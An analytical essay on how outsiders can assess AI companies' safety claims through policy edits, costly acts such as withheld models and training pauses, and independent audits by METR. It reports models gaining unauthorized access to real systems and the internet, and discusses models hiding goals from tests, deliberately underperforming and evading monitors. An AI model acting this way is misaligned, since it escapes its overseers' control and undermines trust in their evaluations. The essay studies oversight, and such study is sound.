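Footnotes deserve particular attention. OpenAI put its exemption for derived models in one, and Anthropic used one for its 2025 change on insiders.

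Comparing two versions of a policy by hand can reveal changes that the changelog leaves out. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a reader who compared the first two versions of the RSP noticed that the old one dealt with "containment", which included stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, while the new one dealt only with security. Anthropic's changelog for that revision lists about a dozen changes but not this one.

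Readers short on time can start with the Watchtower, an online log run by the Midas Project. Gallagher writes that it tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. According to Zhu, it includes edits that companies did not announce, but the group doesn't calculate how common these edits are or test whether other people would classify them the same way.

The Midas Project is an advocacy group that says it works to "counter corporate propaganda", so it has a reason to describe an edit in the worst light. This bias matters less for an edit than for a claim about a company's motives, because once the Watchtower has pointed to an edit, anyone with both versions can check the wording in a few minutes.

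## Acts that cost the company something

Cases where a company lost sales, time or a customer over a safety position are better evidence of how much it would give up for safety than a comparison of two versions of its policy, which shows only what it has promised. Four cases stood out in 2026. Anthropic held back a powerful model and refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI twice paused work on its own models, and Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, made a model worse at hacking.

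For each case, an outsider can ask what the company gave up, whether it could get that back, whether a careless company would have had to give up more, and what other motive could explain the act. The third question is easy to forget, but as in Spence's job market, a sacrifice that careful and careless companies would both make doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program that instead gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. They could then fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Mythos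 had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

By withholding Mythos from everyone but the participants, Anthropic gave up what other customers would have paid for it. It also promised the participants up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The free usage probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because that figure presumably reflects what customers would have paid rather than the cost of computing. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview from June, Amodei said that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially, though he had an obvious reason to say so.

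Anthropic got much of this business back fairly quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | A data leak reveals that the model exists |
| April 7 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview to selected organizations |
| June 1 | Anthropic confidentially files for its share sale |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations and says nobody has yet developed the safeguards that a general release would need |
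| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public |
| October 6 | Anthropic sets up three levels of access for vetted security professionals |

The public could buy a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, nine weeks after the announcement, at 40% of the price Glasswing participants had to pay after their free usage ran out. Filters stopped Fable 5 from answering requests in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and usually passed them to an older model. Nolan reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) that at least 95% of sessions never triggered this switch. The restriction had therefore ended for most customers, but the hacking abilities that prompted it were still not generally available.

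Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to release models of this class widely, so the June release did not break a promise. The timing is odd, though, because Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need safeguards it had "yet to develop", and it made that release a week later. A charitable reading is that it meant filters precise enough to allow legitimate security work, then settled for cruder ones that blocked nearly all security work. Its head of product management for research conceded that the filters would stop some harmless requests. A skeptic will point to the share sale. Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* suggested that a wider release could extend the momentum behind Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. Dated test results would show whether the filters were ready on June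 9 or Anthropic lowered its standard.

### Marketing, or a shortage of chips?

Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Altman called the restriction "fear-based marketing" and told a podcaster it was like building a bomb and then offering to sell people a bomb shelter for $100 million. That figure matches the value of the usage Anthropic was giving participants for free, though they would have to pay after that. Altman also said OpenAI would lean toward broader releases. But Ding notes that OpenAI had been running its own restricted cybersecurity program since February and expanded it shortly after the Mythos announcement. Either OpenAI was using the same marketing, or it also thought that some customers needed vetting.

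Others suspected that Anthropic couldn't have met the demand. Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that this accusation intensified as outside analysis suggested Mythos was less fearsome than billed. Anthropic replied that its only motive was safety.

There is decent evidence that Anthropic was short of computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had performed badly for weeks that spring and that some customers said they had canceled their subscriptions. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company could bring in billions of dollars more revenue if its own employees stopped using its models (Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*). Amodei said the company had planned for computing needs to grow tenfold in a year, and that revenue then more than tripled in a single quarter.

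Restricting Mythos would have cost Anthropic less if the company was short of chips. If every chip was already in use, Anthropic could have served Mythos to a new customer only by taking a chip away from an existing Claude customer, so the restriction would have lost it only the difference between what the two customers paid.

Even if Anthropic was short of chips, that may not be why it limited the release. A company that was only short of chips could have raised the price or capped each customer's usage, and would have had no particular reason to choose customers by whether they maintained critical software. Anthropic's internal capacity plans would help show the reason. If it had set chips aside for a general launch and canceled after seeing the hacking results, safety was probably the main reason. If it had never set any aside, the skeptics have a point.

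Commenters on Hacker News suggested a third motive. They said competitors train their own models on answers from Anthropic's models, and a restricted model is harder to copy. This would explain keeping Mythos from rivals, but Google and Microsoft were among the first to get it.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026).

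InfoQ (2026) reports that skeptics online compared Mythos with GPT-2. OpenAI had staggered GPT-2's release in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. When it released the full version that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many people concluded that the warning had been hype, though a successful staged release would also result in little misuse. The danger from Mythos was easier to confirm because the maintainers of OpenBSD and other affected software had real flaws to patch.

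A careless company would have had less reason to restrict Mythos, because it would have lost the same sales and placed no value on preventing attacks. But it would still have feared blame. If criminals had used Mythos to shut down hospitals that spring, Anthropic would have struggled to sell shares in the fall, whatever its motives. The restriction is therefore good evidence that Anthropic was not both careless and shortsighted. It is weaker evidence that the company would hold back a model for a year if it had no share sale ahead.

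### Refusing the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up working with the Pentagon rather than allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, its two exceptions to "any lawful use."

The contract itself was small. When Anthropic announced it in July 2025, it was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was roughly $4.8 billion, so the company was risking about half a percent of its sales.

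The government's response was a much bigger threat. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first said that every military contractor would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Since Amazon and Google do business with the Pentagon and supply Anthropic's computing power, a ban that broad could have crippled the company. According to Nolan, Amodei replied that the law covered only the direct use of Claude within military contracts.

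Courts have disagreed about the designation. By April, a federal court in California had put it on hold, according to ASIS International. In August, a district court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, Nolan reports. Neither the August nor the September ruling is much evidence of whether Anthropic meant what it said, because the August ruling concerned the government's motives and a company can have a right to say something it doesn't mean.

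Anthropic could not simply reverse its losses from the refusal. It offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during a transition, but Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said publicly that there were no active negotiations. The refusal is therefore stronger evidence than the Mythos restriction, which Anthropic could lift at any time.

The more Anthropic expected to lose by refusing, the stronger the evidence that it valued the two limits. If its leaders expected to lose only the contract, the refusal shows that they valued the limits at more than $25 million a quarter. If they expected Hegseth's ban, they were risking a large part of the business. Board minutes from that week would probably show which they expected.

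Anthropic also gained from the refusal. Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, and Amodei kept the loyalty of staff who might have quit had he given in. It is harder to show that the refusal brought in much revenue. Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that sales grew by about 144% in the second quarter. But Amodei said they had more than tripled in the first quarter, most of which came before the dispute peaked on February 27. He may have been using a different measure, but there is no sign that growth jumped after the dispute peaked.

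A better test would compare Anthropic's sales to companies that hold military contracts with its sales to similar companies that don't, before and after February. If the first group bought less afterward, the designation probably cost Anthropic business even as its total sales grew.

Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" wording, while OpenAI accepted it within hours, with added protections. A company with no objection to surveillance would have had less reason to refuse, since it would have taken the same losses for limits it didn't value. A signal is informative only if companies behave differently, and these two did. But Anthropic also had more to lose by giving in, because its staff and customers had chosen it partly for its principles.

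Amodei said Anthropic had earlier lost several hundred million dollars, a significant share of its revenue at the time, by cutting off access to its models in China. A wish to please Washington could explain that decision but not the Pentagon refusal. Both could be explained by the company wanting a reputation for having principles, or by it actually having them.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It later reported a broader pause, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

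Suppose a company spends $12 billion a year on computing power for training its best models. Eleven days is about 3% of a year, and that share of the computing power would be worth about $360 million. During a pause, the company could still use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. If those uses were worth three quarters as much as the training, it would lose only about $90 million.

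It might also lose some of its lead, which is harder to put a dollar figure on. OpenAI can't recover the 11 days, though its engineers may have used them for work they would otherwise have done later.

The August pause came after the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI could not have kept secret. A careless company in that position would probably have paused too, because a second break-in would have been very hard to explain to a court if it had changed nothing after the first. So the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI is careful.

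The September pause could be more informative. OpenAI says it paused after discovering a problem itself, and that the access involved was limited. If outsiders knew nothing about the incident when the pause began, no outsider could have demanded it. The pause also began two weeks after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, committed the company to withholding further scaling as needed, so OpenAI can fairly say it kept its word.

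A skeptic would answer that OpenAI was protecting itself. Unexpected internet access was close to what had gone wrong in July, and regulators might have imposed a much longer stop after another break-in.

California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control, most of which may have been trivial. A list with dates and severity ratings would help us tell which reading is better, by showing whether OpenAI paused for the most dangerous ones or for those the public was most likely to hear about.

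The changes that followed may be better evidence than the pauses. OpenAI says its frontier training now runs without live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of being told to. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have paused for 11 days and restarted with the same setup. Training without the internet is an installment cost, since it presumably slows some research for as long as the rule lasts.

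### Moonshot's missing training data

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, and the model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

The size of that sacrifice depends on the comparison. The model scored 81% instead of the 90.5% it would have scored with the material, so it failed twice as often. But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%, so Moonshot kept about five sixths of the improvement. The removal doesn't seem to have hurt the model in general. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by early December it led all open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

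The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, and Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Anthropic can put filters between Claude and its users, but people who download a model can leave the filters out. This makes removing dangerous material before training more meaningful in one way, because it is one of the few precautions that still work after people download the model.

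The precaution isn't permanent, however, because someone with enough skill and a collection of hacking material can train the ability back in. Moonshot could do this too and sell a stronger version to security companies, so it may be able to recover most of what it gave up. The public has no similar way to recover if the precaution proves too weak, because nobody can recall a model people have already downloaded.

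A careless company would have lost the same 9.5 points and might have accepted the loss for commercial reasons. Foreign governments could restrict a Chinese model that is very good at hacking, and cloud companies might hesitate to host it. Most customers want help writing code and won't notice the difference.

The size of the sacrifice is also hard to verify. Anyone can check the 81% by running the test on the published model. The 90.5% comes from a version that outsiders don't have, and a higher figure makes Moonshot appear to have given up more. An independent evaluator could settle this by testing both versions. Moonshot could also explain why it considered the 81% version safe enough to publish but not the 90.5% version.

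### How much does a delay cost?

The cost of holding back a single model is hard to estimate from outside. Anthropic has published a figure that seems to help with the cost of delaying new models in general. It reported that models released within the previous six months brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz puts that revenue at $16.8 billion, so at least $13.4 billion in one quarter came from recent models. (The amended prospectus rounds the revenue to $17 billion, which would make it $13.6 billion.)

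A company that delays its models would lose far less than $13.4 billion a quarter, which is roughly the most a general delay could put at risk. If the newest Claude had not existed, most of its customers would have kept paying for the previous model. Anthropic would have lost only the customers who left and the extra usage that the new model attracted.

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. The table below gives a rough estimate for a six-week delay. The first three rows follow from the reported figures, and the last two use assumed percentages.

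| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue from recent models in one quarter | $13.4 billion |
| The same revenue per week | $1.03 billion |
| Revenue from recent models in six weeks | $6.2 billion |
| Part that customers would not spend on older Claude models, if that is 20% | $1.2 billion |
| What remains after the computing needed to serve it, if that takes half | $0.6 billion |

The estimate depends most on the share of customers assumed to leave. Amodei says Anthropic has never relied on customers finding it hard to switch, so many more could leave if a competitor had a clearly better model. If 60% left, the last row would be about $1.9 billion.

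Other effects would lower the cost. New models often come with lower prices, and Nolan reports that these price cuts, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million, partly because it was buying expensive computing power on short-term contracts. Slower growth would have let it buy less. A six-week delay in starting to train a model may also postpone its release by less than six weeks if engineers use the time to prepare.

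But the ceiling covers only sales during the delay. If a competitor took the lead and kept it, Anthropic could go on losing money for years. So outsiders learn less from a delay at a company that is far ahead than from the same delay at a company with a rival close behind.

### When caution pays

All four acts may have been good for business. If holding back a dangerous model for nine weeks loses a company $300 million in sales but earns it a reputation that later brings in $400 million, a company that cares little about safety will do it too.

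Now suppose the reputation is worth only $200 million. The careless company would lose $100 million overall by holding back, so it releases the model. The careful company holds the model back if preventing the attacks is worth more than $100 million to it. Caution reveals a motive only in this second case. Outsiders rarely know which case applies, and the company may not know either when it decides.

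When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in a bank's software, criminals can't use that flaw, so the people it protects don't need to know what Anthropic hoped to gain. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, but the number they have fixed matters more, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. Some of the protection may disappear if a warning makes rivals speed up, as in Ding's model.

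Motive matters more for predicting what a company will do next. A company that is careful because it benefits from caution will probably stop being careful when the benefits end. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Once people can get the same abilities elsewhere, withholding them earns less praise and prevents fewer attacks, but annoys legitimate customers just as much.

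That point may be close. In October, Anthropic was still vetting security professionals before giving them access to its models' full hacking abilities. A few weeks later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Anthropic keeps vetting people after customers start leaving for models that don't require vetting, that will be better evidence of its motives than anything it did in April.

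## Statements that outsiders can check

Outsiders can rely on Moonshot's score of 81% without knowing why the company published it, because they can repeat the test. A company gains little from a false claim that others will soon expose, even if it badly wants customers.

The claims that matter most for safety are harder to check. They concern unreleased models, internal monitoring and security, so an outsider needs the company's help to test them.

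### What a check requires

Outsiders can check a claim only if it is precise enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. If a company says AI has not yet doubled the pace of its research, an evaluator can try to measure the pace. A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to test this way.

The evaluator also needs access, because researchers who work only from public documents can't tell whether a company broke a promise or kept it without reporting it. Gathering evidence for an evaluator can also help a company find its own mistakes before anyone outside reads the evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while staff were gathering transcripts for the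 evaluation group METR, they found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Employees must also feel free to answer an evaluator's questions, and OpenAI's firing of its contact for METR may make employees at other companies less willing to do so.

The evaluator should be independent of the company and free to publish a bad result. Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model. A company that hires three such reviewers separately and publishes only the best verdict has a 49% chance of getting at least one approval. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms of engagement that would prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor.

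### METR's review of the misalignment claim

On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims. It states, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behavior, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model misbehaved.

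Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of that report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". For its March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had also received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed some wording after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

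METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had carefully read all 186 public pages would have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing how a monitor fails could help someone evade it. But it could still have published a lower estimate of how often the monitoring works.

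### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its argument

A conclusion can be right even if much of the argument for it is weak, so METR's verdict need not be contradictory. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that can carry out serious sabotage, tries to, and gets past the safeguards. The figures below are invented.

| | Company's estimate | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that today's model is able to do it | 2% | 2% |
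| Chance that an able model would try | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that the safeguards would fail | 20% | 80% |
| Risk today | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| Risk from a later model with a 60% chance of being able | 0.6% | 24% |

A company and an outside reviewer might both call today's risk low but disagree enormously about a later model. If they agree only because today's model has limited capabilities, their agreement will last only until capabilities improve, so a reader should look at the reviewer's reasons as well as the verdict.

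METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May. Anthropic had claimed in February that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the original report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

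### What the November redactions hid

METR published two more documents on November 5, after a much closer look. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators, held about 15 interviews and examined data on computing power, headcount and AI use. On Anthropic's version of a standard index of AI capabilities, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

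If AI doubles the pace of Anthropic's research, the company can cross the threshold for automated AI research in its own policy. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

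The two versions are technically consistent, since Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But public readers couldn't tell from "not yet" how close the company thought it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

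A precise threshold doesn't help much when plausible estimates range from well below it to well above it. Anthropic could fix this by saying in advance what it will do in that case. For example, it could treat the threshold as crossed once the highest plausible estimate passes two.

Outsiders can't repeat most of the analysis in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern because rivals do learn from safety documents. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that some evidence is hidden, but they have to trust METR's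 interpretation of it.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, but its Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to consult the board and get the approval of the trust that elects most of the board. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

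Reviewers receive the risk report with almost no redactions. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like.

These rules are compulsory only when Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's leaders, board or trust decide whether the omissions are serious enough for the rules to apply. The trust can also request a review at any time, and a separate rule requires an outsider to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The METR reviews so far appear to go beyond this minimum.

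The terms have also improved. In September, Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, although METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). In October, Anthropic could still veto the misalignment review. Under an arrangement announced on October 15, six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

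METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it accepts free use of Anthropic's models for its research. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that this access is very valuable and that METR also lacks independence in other ways. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Anthropic's rules on relatives and housemates don't cover friends. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a program at RAND, to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He concedes there is no proof that the foundation meant the money for METR. METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end their access to its models at any time.

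METR's later reviews are some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism. A reviewer that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call its report "far from adequate". But METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions in May, October and November, and a skeptic could say that a friendly reviewer would criticize the details and approve the conclusion. If a team with no ties to Anthropic read the same private reports and reached the same verdicts, METR's social ties would matter much less. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), so it may be able to arrange such a review.

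### How much assurance an audit gives

"Independently reviewed" can describe anything from reading a company's report to months of work inside its offices. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's word and an assessment of the whole organization. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

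METR's October review would be near the bottom of this scale because it relied on a single document that Anthropic wrote. The work inside Anthropic looks closer to level 2, at least on the pace of research.

Brundage and colleagues also want audits to expire when the facts behind them change. This is a problem for the October review, which covered models from July. METR had evaluated a newer model, Mythos 5.1, seven weeks before the review came out. To keep auditors honest, they propose disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and an oversight body for auditors, like the one for US accounting firms. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, and might benefit if demand for audits grew. Their argument doesn't depend on this interest, because most industries already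 use outside auditors for confidential information.

### What tests of behavior can't show

Even an auditor with full access may have no way to check some claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, but not that it has no hidden goal. A model that hides its goal during testing produces the same test results as a model without one.

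Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and models without one always pass the test. A pass leaves the chance of a hidden goal at 10% if every model with one also passes, but lowers it to about 5% if half of them fail. The natural reply to Seth and Sankarapu is therefore that testing behavior still provides some evidence, as long as models aren't perfect at hiding their goals. But nobody knows how good they are at it, and they may be getting better. In its own report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

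This also affects METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic. A model could deliberately perform badly and look less capable than it is. Anthropic acknowledges that its models' covert abilities might be stronger than it thinks.

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to also examine what happens inside a model. They cite a method that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses by reading a model's internal activity, while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If a check on a whole model worked that well, a pass would lower the 10% chance to about 0.6% or less. But catching single responses in an experiment is easier than finding a hidden goal, and outside evaluators don't usually get the access this method requires. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods aren't mature enough to solve the problem alone, and that ordinary tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as whether a model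 is biased against a particular group.

### Turning a slogan into a claim

"We take safety seriously" can't be false in any way that an outsider could show. Northlake, the invented company, could replace it with this:

"Between January 1 and June 30, 2027, our monitoring will catch at least 95% of the 400 sabotage attempts that the Ashby Institute hides in our coding agents' work. Ashby will design the attempts and won't tell us when to expect them. It will publish the result by July 31, whatever it is."

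This statement, also invented, includes a measure, a period, a threshold and a checker. The number of attempts matters too. If the monitoring caught only 90% of attempts, it would still have a 39% chance of passing a test with 20 attempts, where it would need to catch at least 19. With 400 attempts, its chance of passing would be less than one in a thousand.

Northlake could also pass by flagging nearly everything its agents do, so the claim should include a limit on false alarms, perhaps 1% of ordinary work. Passing would show only that the monitoring catches the kinds of sabotage Ashby thought of, not that Northlake's models have no hidden goals. But Northlake would have to build monitoring that worked, even if it only wanted good publicity.
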